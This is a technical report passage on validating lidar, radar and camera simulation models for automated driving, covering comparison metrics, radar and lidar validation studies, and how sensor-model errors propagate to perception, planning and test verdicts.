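A lidar emits laser pulses and calculates the distance to an object from the time the echo takes to return. Its electronics turn the echoes into a point cloud, a set of points in space. Software then groups the points into objects and classifies each object.

An automotive radar emits radio waves whose frequency rises in repeated ramps. From the echoes it calculates the received power for every combination of distance, speed and direction. In *Enhancing Radar Model Validation Methodology for Virtual Validation of Automated Driving Functions*, Elster (2025) calls this block of numbers the radar cuboid. Cells whose power stands out from the surrounding noise become detections, and software combines these into objects. In a camera, a chip records the brightness of each pixel, an image processor turns this raw image into a colour picture, and a neural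 network finds the objects in it.

| Stage | Lidar | Radar | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Echo strength over time | Power in each cell of distance, speed and direction | Brightness of each pixel behind its colour filter |
| Processed measurement | Point cloud | Detections | Finished picture |
| Object list | Type, position and size of each object | Position, speed and size of each object | Type and position of each object |

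An engineer can compare a sensor model with the real sensor at any stage of signal processing. Comparing them at a later stage involves less data but hides more of the model's errors. Suppose the real radar receives an echo from a car 20 dB above the detection threshold, and the model calculates one 5 dB above it. (Every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power.) Both produce a detection, so the outputs match. If heavy rain weakens both echoes by 8 dB, the real radar still detects the car and the simulated one does not.

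Production sensors often don't give access to the early stages of their signal processing. In *Introducing a Development Method for Active Perception Sensor Simulations* (2025), researchers from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the simulation company Persival could check a lidar model only against the point cloud, the real lidar's only output. Object lists are usually available, but if a car is missing from the list, the error may be in the sensor model or in the software that recognises cars.

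### Idealised, statistical and physics-based models

The simplest sensor models are idealised. *Towards a Generally Accepted Validation Methodology for Sensor Models* (Rosenberger, Wendler and colleagues, 2019) defines an idealised lidar model as one that follows infinitely thin beams to the nearest surface, using the range and resolution from the data sheet. If the model also covers the recognition software, it may list every object within range, including a pedestrian hidden behind a truck. Such models are fast and suit early tests of whether software works at least with perfect inputs.

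Statistical models add errors with the frequency and size observed in recordings. These errors can match the real sensor's on average but occur in the wrong situations. If a radar misses 5% of cars, a statistical model may leave out a random 5%, whereas the real radar may mostly miss cars next to a guardrail. A simulated test with a guardrail would then be too easy.

Physics-based models calculate how waves travel, reflect and weaken. For radar, the exact method is to solve Maxwell's equations on a fine grid. *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing* (Ngo, Bauer and Resch, 2020) rules this out for the space around a whole vehicle because the computation takes too long. At 77 GHz, the wavelength is just under 4 mm, so a box the size of a car contains about 200 billion cells at the usual ten cells per wavelength.

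Most physics-based models use ray tracing, which treats waves as rays that bounce off surfaces. This needs much less computation than simulating the waves directly, but it requires the shape and material of every object the rays can hit.

Many models mix these approaches. Rosenberger and colleagues call such models phenomenological. In the radar model that Elster tested, for example, a simulation tool traces the rays, the model turns them into a radar cuboid, and random noise fills the cells that no ray reached.

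Some teams instead train a model on recordings, so they don't have to describe materials and wave effects. Ngo and colleagues point out that most of these recordings come from test sites with simple surroundings, so the trained model may do badly in a busy street.

### Why the comparison is difficult

Whether a weak echo becomes a detection depends on the noise at that instant. If the real radar detects a distant motorcycle in half of all frames, a perfect model also detects it in half, but the two agree in only about half of the frames. Engineers therefore have to compare distributions over many repetitions, as with the lane changes described earlier. However, Rosenberger and colleagues consider it almost impossible to repeat a scenario with several moving objects exactly.

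The values within a frame also depend on one another. Suppose a lidar measures 400 points on a parked car, each with a random error of 2 cm. If the errors are independent, the average distance is accurate to 1 mm. But if the team has placed the simulated car 2 cm too far forward, all 400 points are off by the same 2 cm. A statistical test then shows an error twenty times as large as expected from chance, which looks like a fault in the sensor model even though the only fault is the car's position in the simulated scene.

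How accurately a team can copy a scene depends partly on how accurately it can measure positions. Elster tested a satellite-based positioning system of the kind most teams use as their reference. A car drove through light barriers at known positions and over lines of foam on the road that showed its sideways position. The system's error was up to 3.8 cm lengthwise and 4.5 cm sideways, though some of this came from the positioning of the barriers. In a second experiment, a tow bar of known length connected two cars, each with its own positioning system. The length calculated from the two systems varied by about 2 cm at steady speed.

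The simulation tool can add its own error. Elster loaded the tow-bar drives into two commercial simulators and measured the bar's length again. In one simulator the length stayed within the accuracy of the positioning system, but in the other it sometimes didn't, mainly while the cars were accelerating or braking. Simulators fill in the positions between recorded points, and some steer the simulated car along the recorded path instead of placing it there.

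Materials are an open-ended problem for sensor models. Martin Holder, also at Darmstadt, proposed validating a radar model one effect at a time, with experiments designed to disprove the theory behind each effect. He tested the strength of a car's reflection with a single car driving a slalom. Elster repeated this with 14 vehicles, each driving the slalom ten times in front of six identical radars mounted one above the other. Mounting height made little difference, except for the lowest radar, but reflection strength differed by up to 7 dB between vehicles.

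A 7 dB difference is a factor of five in power. Received power falls with the fourth power of distance, so a car that reflects 7 dB less has to be about a third closer to return the same signal. The vehicles also reflected from different places. The VW Beetle's side sills are shaped like a corner reflector, which sends radar waves straight back, and a VW Crafter van produced strong detections at its front wheel arches. Elster concluded that no single reflection profile represents all cars. Validating a model on a Toyota Auris is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate for the Beetle, and even weaker evidence for a van with a ladder on its roof.

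Weather multiplies the cases again, since water changes how the road and every other surface reflects.

### Lidar: distances between clouds and occupied cells

The Chamfer distance is a common metric for comparing two point clouds. The engineer measures the distance from each real point to the nearest simulated point and averages these distances. They then do the same from the simulated points to the real ones and add the two averages.

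The Chamfer distance responds strongly to shifts and weakly to missing points. Suppose the real lidar measures a point every 2 cm along a wall, and the simulated one measures only every second of these points. Every simulated point then coincides with a real one, and half of the real points are 2 cm from the nearest simulated one, so the Chamfer distance is 1 cm. If the simulated wall has all its points but is 5 cm too far back, the distance is 10 cm. Losing half of the points increases the distance a tenth as much as the 5 cm shift, although it may have a greater effect on software that needs a minimum number of points to recognise an object.

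If both lidar point clouds are twice as dense, losing half of the points increases the Chamfer distance by only 0.5 cm. This fits a 2025 comparison of lidar metrics by Ali and colleagues. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations* (Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the comparison found the Chamfer distance to be only moderately sensitive to density, especially in dense clouds.

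Averaging the distance between real and simulated points over a whole scan hides errors on small objects. If a simulated scan of 100,000 points lacks the 50 points on a pedestrian, and the nearest other points are 3 m away, the average rises by only 1.5 mm.

Occupancy grids allow a comparison based on counting cells instead of measuring distances. Rosenberger and colleagues recorded a drive through a parking area with four parked cars and a pedestrian pushing a shopping trolley, then simulated it. They divided the surroundings into cells and calculated the occupied cells ratio, which is the share of cells with real points that also contain simulated points, with 1 being a perfect match.

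In a plot, the real and simulated points on one of the cars looked much alike. The overlap ratio got worse with distance, and Rosenberger and colleagues concluded that the simulation fails if high overlap is required at long range.

Simulated points in cells that should be empty do not lower the ratio, so a simulation that filled every cell would score 1. The ratio also depends on where the cell boundaries lie. With 10 cm cells, a wall 4 cm behind a boundary can move back 5 cm and stay in the same row of cells. If the wall is 9 cm behind the boundary, a 2 cm shift back moves all its points into the next row, and its score drops from 1 to 0.

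To avoid this, Rosenberger and colleagues recommend grid cells at least ten times as large as the error of the reference data. The positions in their parking test were accurate only to about 10 cm, so the rule would require 1 m cells. A pedestrian would then fill one or two cells, and the grid would show almost nothing about the pedestrian's shape. They used cells of about 10 cm instead and themselves concluded that such grids may be unsuitable without better reference data.

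### The density similarity score

Degenstein and colleagues, at the Technical University of Applied Sciences Augsburg, compare something simpler: how many lidar points land on an object at each distance. The team draws a box around the object in every frame, counts the points inside and sorts the frames into distance bins 1 m wide. In bin i, the real lidar measures r_i points per frame on average and the simulated one s_i. The density similarity score is

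DSS = max( 0, 1 − (1/N) · Σ |s_i − r_i| / r_i )

where N is the number of bins in which the real lidar measured any points. The other bins drop out because the formula would divide by zero. A score of 1 means that the counts agree in every bin, and 0 means that they differ by 100% or more on average.

The score was tried on a RoboSense Ruby Plus, a lidar with 128 laser beams. The beams cover angles from 15° above the horizon to 25° below it, but 104 of them lie between 3.81° above and 6.51° below, where distant road users appear. The CARLA simulator spaces its beams evenly, so far fewer of them hit distant road users. A 1.7 m tall pedestrian 50 m away covers about 2° of the vertical view, enough for about 19 of the real lidar's beams but only 6 evenly spaced ones.

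The team set up CARLA's lidar in three ways. They ran each test both in reality and in simulation, with a pedestrian or a vehicle moving away from a stationary car in a straight line at walking pace.

| Simulated lidar | Beams | Score, pedestrian | Score, vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 128, evenly spaced over the full range of angles, as a user would set them from the data sheet | 0.213 | 0.267 |
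| High density | 104, evenly spaced over the central range only | 0.558 | 0.656 |
| Custom | 128, at the real lidar's angles, which required changing CARLA's source code | 0.559 | 0.709 |

The simple version matches the data sheet in number of beams, points per second and field of view, but scores far worse than the others. A simulated lidar configured from its specifications can therefore still be a poor match for the real sensor. The score detects this problem without access to the simulator's internals or a trained recognition network.

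The ranking between the other two is less certain. Degenstein and colleagues used one run for each combination of road user and lidar, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary between runs. The 0.001 lead for the pedestrian is too small to rank them, and even the 0.053 lead for the vehicle may be partly chance. The simulated pedestrian also differed in shape from the real one, which probably lowered all three scores.

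An average score can be high even when the error is large at the distance that matters most. Suppose the real lidar measures 100, 50 and 20 points on a pedestrian in three bins, from near to far, and the simulated one measures 150, 40 and 20. The errors are 50%, 20% and 0%, so the score is 0.77, higher than any in the table, despite the 50% error in the nearest bin. In a test up to 250 m, the first 10 m make up at most 4% of the bins, which may be why the high-density version scored as well as the custom one for the pedestrian. The high-density version has no beams steeper than 6.51°, so from a height of 2 m it would hit a pedestrian 5 m away only above 1.43 m, roughly the head and shoulders.

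The formula has two more blind spots:

- **Points where there should be none.** If the real lidar loses the pedestrian at 150 m and the simulated one still measures three points per frame at 200 m, the score doesn't change, because those bins drop out. The simulated car could then brake for pedestrians that the real car has not detected.
- **Too many and too few points.** A simulated lidar that measures nothing at all scores 0, and so does one that measures twice as many points as the real lidar in every bin.

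Degenstein and colleagues set no acceptance threshold. They write that the required score depends on the simulation's purpose, and they present the method as an early check for gross mistakes. The method also does not assess where in the box the points lie or how bright they are.

### Camera images: pixels, structure and features

Real and simulated camera images have the same pixel grid, and the simplest metric for comparing them is the root mean square error of the pixel values. This metric does not reflect how much a difference matters for driving. Suppose a simulated image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is correct except that it is 10 brightness levels too light, out of 255. Its error is 10. If the image instead has the right brightness but lacks a distant pedestrian, who covers 10 by 25 pixels and differs from the background by 50 levels, its error is about 0.55, roughly one eighteenth as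 large.

Pixel metrics also require an almost perfect copy of the scene. If the image spans 60°, one pixel covers about 1.1 cm at 20 m. A reference error of 4 cm, which is within the range Elster measured, shifts a car by more than three pixels, so every edge in the image counts as an error.

The structural similarity index compares the two images in small windows, often 11 by 11 pixels, and combines how closely each pair of windows agrees in average brightness, contrast, and pattern of light and dark. It penalizes uniform brightness changes less than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does, and blurred lane markings more. The index still needs aligned images, and it usually averages over all windows. The pedestrian above affects about 700 of two million windows, so even if all 700 scored 0, the average would fall from 1 to 0.9997.

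Feature-distribution scores avoid the alignment problem by comparing two collections of images instead of pairs. The best known is the Fréchet inception distance. A neural network trained to classify photographs converts each image into 2,048 numbers, known as features. The engineer calculates the averages μ and the covariances Σ (how the features vary together) for the real and the simulated collection. The distance is

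‖μ_real − μ_sim‖² + Tr( Σ_real + Σ_sim − 2·(Σ_real·Σ_sim)^½ )

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first part measures how far apart the averages are, and the second how differently the features vary.

The Fréchet Inception Distance compares real and simulated images using the means and covariances of features extracted by a neural network. Each covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries, so a few hundred images are too few for a stable result. If the real images show more trees than the simulated ones, the distance grows even if the camera model is perfect. The network was trained on everyday photographs, so its features may barely capture effects such as a faint reflection inside the lens. Because the distance has no physical unit, there is no physical basis for deciding whether a value of 30 is good enough. The distance also scores a whole collection,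 so it cannot show that a particular image is right, which is what a test case needs.

A narrower measurement, such as the lane-marking contrast in the European guidance, is often easier to interpret. An engineer can relate that contrast to a lane-detection function, but it covers only that function.

### From a proposed general method to a double metric

In 2019, Rosenberger and colleagues adapted Viehof's procedure for vehicle dynamics to sensor models, hoping that the result would become generally accepted. It has six stages:

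1. Define the requirements, starting from the software under test. Object tracking, for example, hardly reacts to noise on single lidar points but depends heavily on the L-shaped outline that a car's two visible sides form in the point cloud.
2. Choose scenarios and metrics. A sensitivity analysis, which varies the model's inputs to see which ones change the output most, shows where the model is most likely to fail.
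3. Prepare the measuring equipment and the processing of the data.
4. Drive the scenarios several times, check that the reference data are accurate enough, and only then simulate the same drives.
5. Look for errors in the measurements, then in the choice of scenarios, and finally in the model.
6. Combine the results from all scenarios.

They added the stage 4 check of the reference data in response to the problem in their parking test. They also allow the team to improve the model after stage 5 and try again.

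A model that passes has only "sample validity", meaning that a systematic attempt to refute it on selected samples has failed. For each sample, the team compares the range of metric values from the real repetitions with the range from the simulated ones. The label is green if the simulated values lie inside the real range, yellow if the ranges partly overlap and red if they don't overlap. Green is easier to reach when the real sensor's measurements scatter widely, so the colours alone do not show whether the model is accurate enough for a test.

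The 2019 paper did not settle which metric to use. Rosenberger (2023) compared the candidates in a dissertation, selected the area metric, and extended it into the double validation metric described earlier. Rosenberger applied it to lidar measurements and accounted for uncertainty in the reference data by simulating each scene with several slightly different positions.

Elster found a weakness in how the metric handles a group of runs. The metric treats their scatter as a band, as it does with uncertain parameters. If one data set varies widely enough to enclose the other, both parts of the metric are zero, even if most of the runs are quite different. Elster therefore compares every run with every other run and reports the spread of the results.

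### Radar power under the double metric

Before testing any model, Elster used the metric to compare the real radar with itself. On two days, the team set up the same radar on an airfield, recorded eight one-minute measurements with no object in view, and dismantled everything. Each recording contained about 1.5 million power values. The median bias between the two days was 0.3 dB and the scatter difference 0.19 dB, mostly because the radar did not point in exactly the same direction. With a parked Volvo XC90 in view, rain changed both values by about 1 dB compared with dry weather.

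As with the repeated lane changes, the threshold should not be smaller than this scatter, which is a few tenths of a decibel here. A model of this kind of rain has to reproduce a difference of only 1 dB.

An area metric calculated over all cells at once can hide a large local error. Suppose a frame has 1,800 cells and a car fills four of them. If the model's power is 30 dB too low in those four and correct everywhere else, the area metric over the whole frame is at most 0.07 dB. That is smaller than the difference between repeated measurements with the real radar, even though the modelled car is a thousand times too faint. Elster therefore also calculated the metric for each cell and plotted the results over a satellite image of the airfield, so that an engineer can see where an error occurs.

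The team tested the model with a corner reflector, a metal target that returns a strong and predictable echo, about 30 m from the radar. They calibrated the model with the reflector straight ahead and validated it with the reflector 8° to the side. They recorded five real measurements and ran 15 simulations, one with the measured values and two for each of seven uncertain quantities, one at its upper limit and one at its lower limit. Simulating every combination of these values would have taken 2,187 runs.

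The team measured the corner reflector's edge as 24 cm ± 5 mm. The reflector's echo grows with the fourth power of its edge length, so a 5 mm error changes the echo's power by about 0.36 dB, more than the difference between the two test days.

The model's errors were far larger than that:

| Location | Error in power | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| At the reflector | Bias of about 30 dB, scatter difference of 3.6 to 5 dB | The calibration used the reflection strength in the detections and left the power in the cells too low |
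| Same distance, different direction | Up to 55 dB | No simulated ray returned from there. Elster suspects an effect in the real radar's signal processing that the reflector triggers |
| Edge between runway and grass | 15 to 25 dB | A persistent bias along the boundary |

The first error is probably easy to correct by calibrating at the right stage. The second is more worrying because the model has no mechanism that could produce an echo from an empty patch of asphalt, so tuning its parameters would not help. Software that received the real data might respond to such an echo. Elster found this error only because the comparison included directions with no objects in them.

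Elster's study covers one radar, one model and one small target on an open airfield, so its results are weak evidence about radar models in general, though its method is easier to transfer. NVIDIA also used simple tests for the radar model in its DRIVE Sim simulator. It based three scenarios on the real radar's specification, testing detection across the field of view, separation of neighbouring objects, and accuracy in motion. Elster objects that NVIDIA compared only averages and standard deviations, left out the uncertainty of the reference data, and did not assess the returned power.

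### Letting identical sensors set the threshold

The double metric gives errors in decibels or centimetres but does not set a limit on how large they may be. *Introducing a Development Method for Active Perception Sensor Simulations* tries to derive a limit from the differences between sensors of the same type. For example, if two lidars from the same production line differ by 4 mm, a model that differs from one of them by 3 mm would be within the limit.

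The researchers mounted three Ouster OS1 lidars one after another on the same stand in a corridor at night. They measured a 1 m square target with 80% reflectance at ten distances up to 90 m, collecting 2,000 frames each time. They used half of the frames from one lidar to calibrate the model and the other half to validate it. The comparison used only the beam closest to the centre.

The lidar model's beam direction and its random noise in distance and direction were all within the thresholds. Its average distance fell outside them in most cases, but the thresholds seemed more likely to be at fault than the model. Between two of the recordings, the model's error changed by at most 0.26 mm, while the permitted range shrank from about 9 mm to 4 mm. With only three lidars, the thresholds depended on how much those particular units differed.

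The researchers then replaced the limits with the manufacturer's stated accuracy of ±3 cm, and every case passed. The new range is 60 mm wide, about 7 to 15 times as wide as the old ones for those two recordings. Choosing a looser limit after a failed test is a weak basis for a safety argument, even if the old limit was poor. Basing the limit on the needs of the driving software, as the researchers recommend for future work, would have been stronger. They also suspect that limits from identical sensors are stricter than most tests need.

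### Effects that still lack a validated model

The corridor result holds for one beam hitting one bright, flat target head-on, indoors, with nothing moving. The researchers list what a usable lidar model would need next: echo strength, darker and differently angled surfaces, missing points, distortion from objects moving during a scan, and weather. The German lidar-testing specification DIN SAE SPEC 91471 already describes targets with 10% and 50% reflectance and a retroreflector. In 2024, Elster knew of no similar catalogue of radar targets.

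Modeling one effect more accurately may not be enough to make simulated lidar realistic. Manivasagam and colleagues, cited by Degenstein and colleagues, compared paired real and simulated lidar scenes and found that realism depends on many effects together, including pulses that return no echo, false points, several echoes from one pulse, and the exact shape of other road users.

Radar reflections that reach the sensor by way of the road or a wall are among the hardest effects to model. Elster's measurements also showed difficulties with plants moving in the wind, wet asphalt and differences between car models. Wheels are difficult too, because the part of a rolling tyre that touches the road is momentarily still, so its echo looks like one from the road. The radar in these tests did not measure height, and Elster expects that newer radars that do, or that have finer resolution, could give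 different results. For cameras, the difficult effects include glare, water drops on the lens and flickering LED lights. No generally accepted validation appears to exist for any of these.

PerCollECT, a public collection, arranges the known effects of lidar, radar and camera in a tree that links each effect to its causes. It helps teams avoid forgetting an effect but gives no numbers, so they cannot use it to determine how much glare or spray a model has to reproduce. A companion method identifies the effects that matter for a given driving function from two experts' ratings of how often each effect occurs and how badly it would disturb the function. This works for software whose rules the experts know. But much recognition software now consists of neural networks, and even their developers often cannot predict which small change in the signal will make a network miss a pedestrian.

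## Effects of sensor-model error on perception and driving results

Engineers can run the same recognition software on the real sensor's output and on the simulated output for the same scene, then compare the detected objects, how the car drives, and finally whether it passes the test. This way, they don't have to predict which signal errors matter to a neural network. They may find that a sensor model is good enough for a test despite poor signal-level scores, or inadequate despite good ones.

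### How a signal error reaches the verdict

Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle on a highway. The simulated lidar returns too many points from distant objects, so the software detects the vehicle at 100 m in the simulation but only at 80 m on the road. The car starts to brake half a second after detection and decelerates at 6 m/s².

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Real car (detection at 80 m) | Simulated car (detection at 100 m) |
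|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 78 m | Stops 2 m short | Stops 22 m short |
| 110 km/h | 93 m | Hits the vehicle at about 45 km/h | Stops 7 m short |

The sensor model has the same error in both rows. The error doesn't affect the verdict at 100 km/h, but it hides a collision at 110 km/h.

A signal error changes the verdict only if it changes what the software detects, the changed detection changes the manoeuvre, and the changed manoeuvre changes whether the car meets the test's criterion. The error can disappear at any of these steps. Tracking software may bridge a missed detection by using the object's last known speed, the car may not need to react to an object two lanes away, and late braking may still leave enough room. The error can also grow, for example if the software misses a car at the moment it decides whether to overtake. Each step therefore needs its own evidence:

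| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Signal to detection | The same recognition software processes real and simulated signals from the same scene, and engineers compare the results object by object |
| Detection to manoeuvre | The same planner, the software that chooses the car's path, receives both sets of detections |
| Manoeuvre to verdict | The team repeats the same test case in reality and in simulation and compares how often the car fails |

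Detections and plans are easiest to compare in an open loop. In a closed loop, the simulated car may brake earlier than the real one did, and from then on there are no real sensor recordings from its positions to compare against.

### Radar models and object tracking

Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2021), in *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception*, judged three radar models by their output and by how that output affected tracking software. They recorded drives on a proving ground, with precise satellite positioning in every car, and recreated them in simulation. The first model, an idealised one, spread detections evenly along the outline of each car in view. The second, a data-driven model, drew detections from statistics learned from a real radar. The third used ray tracing in CARLA.

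In one scenario, a car drove a figure of eight in front of a stationary radar. Ngo and colleagues scaled their scores to between 0 and 1 and weighted them equally in their overall score. The last two rows are also equally weighted averages of these scores.

| Measure | Idealised | Data-driven | Ray tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between real and simulated detections (0 is best) | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
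| Difference in measured speeds (0 is best) | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Overlap of the tracked car outlines (1 is best) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Average error of the detections | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Average error of the tracking | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The idealised model had by far the worst detections but, by a tiny margin, the best tracking. The tracking software followed the car closely with real radar data, and evenly spread points also make a car easy to follow. The ray-tracing model placed most points on the visible edge of the car, which shifted the whole track by a constant amount.

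The idealised model's good result is weak evidence for using it elsewhere, because the real radar had no problems in this scenario. If the real radar had lost the car behind a truck, the idealised model might have kept reporting it.

Across eight scenarios, all three models did worse with several vehicles than with one, probably because they leave out reflections that reach the radar via other surfaces. The ray-tracing model had the lowest overall error in almost every scenario, but the data-driven model did best when several cars crossed in front of the radar. The overall error weights detections and tracks equally. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that some uses depend more on one than the other, so a team testing a planner should look at the tracking scores separately.

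### Following a lidar error through to the planned path

*Towards Zero Domain Gap* (Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, 2023) traced errors in simulated lidar data from the signal to the planner. A test car with three lidars recorded twenty 20-second highway snippets in California. The researchers rebuilt each snippet in simulation, with every road user in its recorded position. They gave the real and simulated lidar data to the same driving software, which detects other road users, forecasts their movement and plans the car's own path for the next five seconds.

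One way to compare detections on real and simulated data is to treat the software's output on real data as correct, including its mistakes, because a simulator for testing also has to reproduce missed cars and false detections. The more common method calculates average precision, a score for how many objects a detector finds and how many it reports wrongly, on each dataset and compares the two scores. These scores can be identical even when the detections differ. For example, if the software misses cars 1 to 10 out of 100 in reality and cars 91 to 100 in simulation, it finds 90% of the cars both times, but its decisions differ for twenty cars.

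To find out which lidar effects matter, the researchers copied individual features of the real scans into the simulated ones, or switched off parts of the simulation:

| Simulated lidar | Difference in average precision | Agreement of detections (1 is best) | Error in forecasts | Distance between plans, five seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 0.047 | 0.77 | 1.74 m | 3.22 m |
| Without motion blur | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.73 m | 4.62 m |
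| With the real multiple echoes | 0.044 | 0.79 | 1.58 m | 2.71 m |
| With the real stray points | 0.046 | 0.81 | 1.43 m | 3.21 m |
| With both echoes and stray points | 0.056 | 0.83 | 1.35 m | 2.50 m |
| With real distances, and without points that the real lidar lacked | 0.009 | 0.93 | 0.42 m | 0.92 m |

Motion blur occurs because the lidar takes a tenth of a second to complete a full turn, during which a car at highway speed moves about 3 m. Leaving it out worsened the results more than any other change in the table. Multiple echoes come from pulses that hit more than one surface. They make up only about 5% of the points, but adding them brought the plans half a metre closer together.

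Adding the stray points made the scans more realistic and improved both detections and forecasts, but it did not bring the plans closer together. Replacing the detailed background with a bare road surface made detections and forecasts slightly worse but reduced the distance between plans from 3.22 to 3.13 m. That difference is small and might not hold on other roads, but it shows that ranking simulators by their detections can give a different order from ranking them by their plans.

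The effect of beam spacing also became smaller at later stages of the software. In the Augsburg comparison of lidar set-ups described earlier, evenly spaced beams scored less than half as well as beams at the real angles. Here, with different lidars, the same simplification reduced detection agreement only from 0.77 to 0.73 and increased the distance between plans by 0.13 m.

The study covers less than seven minutes of highway driving and does not establish whether the differences in planned position would change a test's verdict. A 3 m shift along an empty lane is harmless, but a shift of the same size to the side may cause a collision with another car. Because the comparison was open-loop, it also does not show whether such differences would grow or shrink once the car acted on them.

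Comparisons of this kind can cover only the parts of the signal that the software uses. In a similar study, *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (2023), researchers replayed recorded race-track drives in simulation and compared the results of object detectors. They left out the brightness of the lidar points because they had not validated it, so the results give little information about detectors that use brightness, for example to recognise lane markings.

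### The same test on four benches

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, carried the comparison through to failures. They used a small model car on indoor tracks and ran the same tests in four ways:

- **Software-in-the-loop.** Everything was simulated.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop.** The real car drove, but the driving software received only simulated sensor data.
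- **Mixed reality.** The real car drove and used its real sensors, and a program inserted simulated obstacles into the camera images and lidar data.
- **Real test.** The car, sensors and obstacles were all real.

The experiments used two driving systems. One was a neural network, trained on real images from the first room, that turned camera images directly into steering commands. The other used lidar to find obstacles and then planned a path around them. A run failed if the car left the track or hit an obstacle.

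| Test | System | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy track | Camera | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | Lidar | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Camera | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | Lidar | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Different room | Camera | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
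| | Lidar | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the bend, the pure simulation gave false alarms for the camera system and false confidence for the lidar system. In the other room, it gave false confidence for the camera system too.

The researchers then bypassed perception to find the cause of the lidar failures, giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles in both the real car and the simulation. All eight runs succeeded in each case, and the average difference between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 m. The failures therefore came from perception, and the vehicle model was good enough for this track. A team can use the same method on a full-size car if the software separates perception from planning, but not if a single network does both.

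Vehicle-in-the-loop testing corrected the car's motion but not the test result. In one test with fixed throttle, the simulated car travelled 0.87 m farther than the real distance of 2.87 m, while the real car on the vehicle-in-the-loop bench travelled almost exactly the right distance. The camera system still failed all five runs on the bend because it was receiving simulated images.

Images that score as more realistic may or may not change the test result. Structural similarity to real images was 0.21 for simulated images and 0.93 for mixed-reality images. On the bend, the camera system failed every run with simulated images and passed every run with mixed-reality images, as it did in reality. On the easy track, it passed every run with both. The software-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop tests used the same simulated sensors, but the lidar system failed none of eight runs in one and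 two of eight in the other. With so few runs, that difference may be chance.

The best result, the match between mixed reality and the real test, is also less precise than it looks, because four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 16% to 84%. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that the car was small, the tracks were simple and the simulator was not photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the errors. They expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but to a different degree.

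### Vehicle-in-the-loop tests of full-size cars

AD-VILS is a vehicle-in-the-loop platform that Oh developed. *XILS Credibility Assessment and Scenario Representativeness Methodology Based on Geometric Similarity Analysis* (2025), from Kookmin University in Seoul, describes how Oh assessed its reliability and extends the method. The team repeats each scenario several times on a real road and several times on the bench, records the important quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, and calculates the similarity of every pair of runs:

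S = ⅓ · [ f₁ + (1 − f₂) + (1 − f₃) ]

Here f₁ is the correlation between the two curves, f₂ is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the reference values, and f₃ combines the errors in size and timing. Two identical curves score 1.

The method derives two indices from these scores for each quantity and for each scenario. The correlation index measures how similar the bench runs are to the real ones, and the applicability index shows whether the bench runs are more repeatable than the real ones. A low score for one quantity can point to the faulty part of the bench, such as the sensor model.

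A bench test can be very similar to a road test and still give a different pass/fail result. If the bench overestimates the distance to the car ahead by 10% throughout, the correlation is 1, both errors are 0.1, and the similarity score is 0.93. If the minimum allowed distance is 2 m and the closest distance on the road is 1.9 m, the car fails on the road but passes on the bench, where the distance is 2.09 m.

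The 2025 extension adds an index for the car's motion and compares score patterns at different speeds. It concludes that speed is not a dominant factor, so a team can assess the bench with one representative speed per scenario. This could save many track tests, but the conclusion applies to the similarity scores, not the verdicts. In the highway example above, the sensor error was the same at both speeds, but the verdict changed.

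### What happens when the team retrains the network

The result of comparing simulated and real detections or driving depends on the software that processed the sensor signals. Suppose the real lidar measures 10 points on a distant pedestrian and the simulated one measures 20. A detector that needs at least 5 points finds the pedestrian in both. If developers then retrain it to reduce false detections and the new version needs 15 points, it finds the pedestrian only in simulation. The sensor model hasn't changed, but it is no longer valid enough for this test.

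The main weakness of judging a sensor model through the software is that the result may not hold for the next software version. Developers may retrain a network every few weeks, and each new version can react to different features of the signal. The result can also depend heavily on which system is used. In the model-car tests, the same simulated bend was too hard for one system and too easy for the other. Signal-level scores don't have this problem because they don't involve the detector.

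Nobody seems to have measured how quickly such results stop being valid. A team that has stored its paired real and simulated signals can run each new version of the software on them overnight and compare the detections and open-loop plans. But it has to repeat the track tests, because the new version might have driven differently and so produced different recordings.

*Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) recommends keeping validation results with the vehicle condition and software state that produced them. In this report's terms, the software version belongs in the sensor model's validity domain, along with weather and distance.

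Training on simulated data can make the problem worse. If a team trains its detector on images from the simulator it later uses for testing, the detector may do better on simulated images than on real ones. The test would then be too easy, and a comparison made before the training could not reveal this.

### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

Developers can train a neural network, such as a neural radiance field (NeRF), on recordings from a real drive to produce images of the same street from new viewpoints, instead of designing a virtual street by hand. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* that a simulator built this way is trustworthy only if the driving software perceives real and rendered data in the same way, and that many scenes will remain hard to reconstruct faithfully.

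A team can check a rebuilt scene by rendering the image at each recorded camera position and comparing it with the recording. This check works only on the recorded path. If the car under test swerves 3 m to the left, the simulator has to fill in surfaces that the camera never saw, such as the far side of a parked van, and there is no real image to compare with. Such a simulator is therefore easiest to trust when the driving software behaves as the recorded car did, and hardest to trust in tests of unusual reactions.

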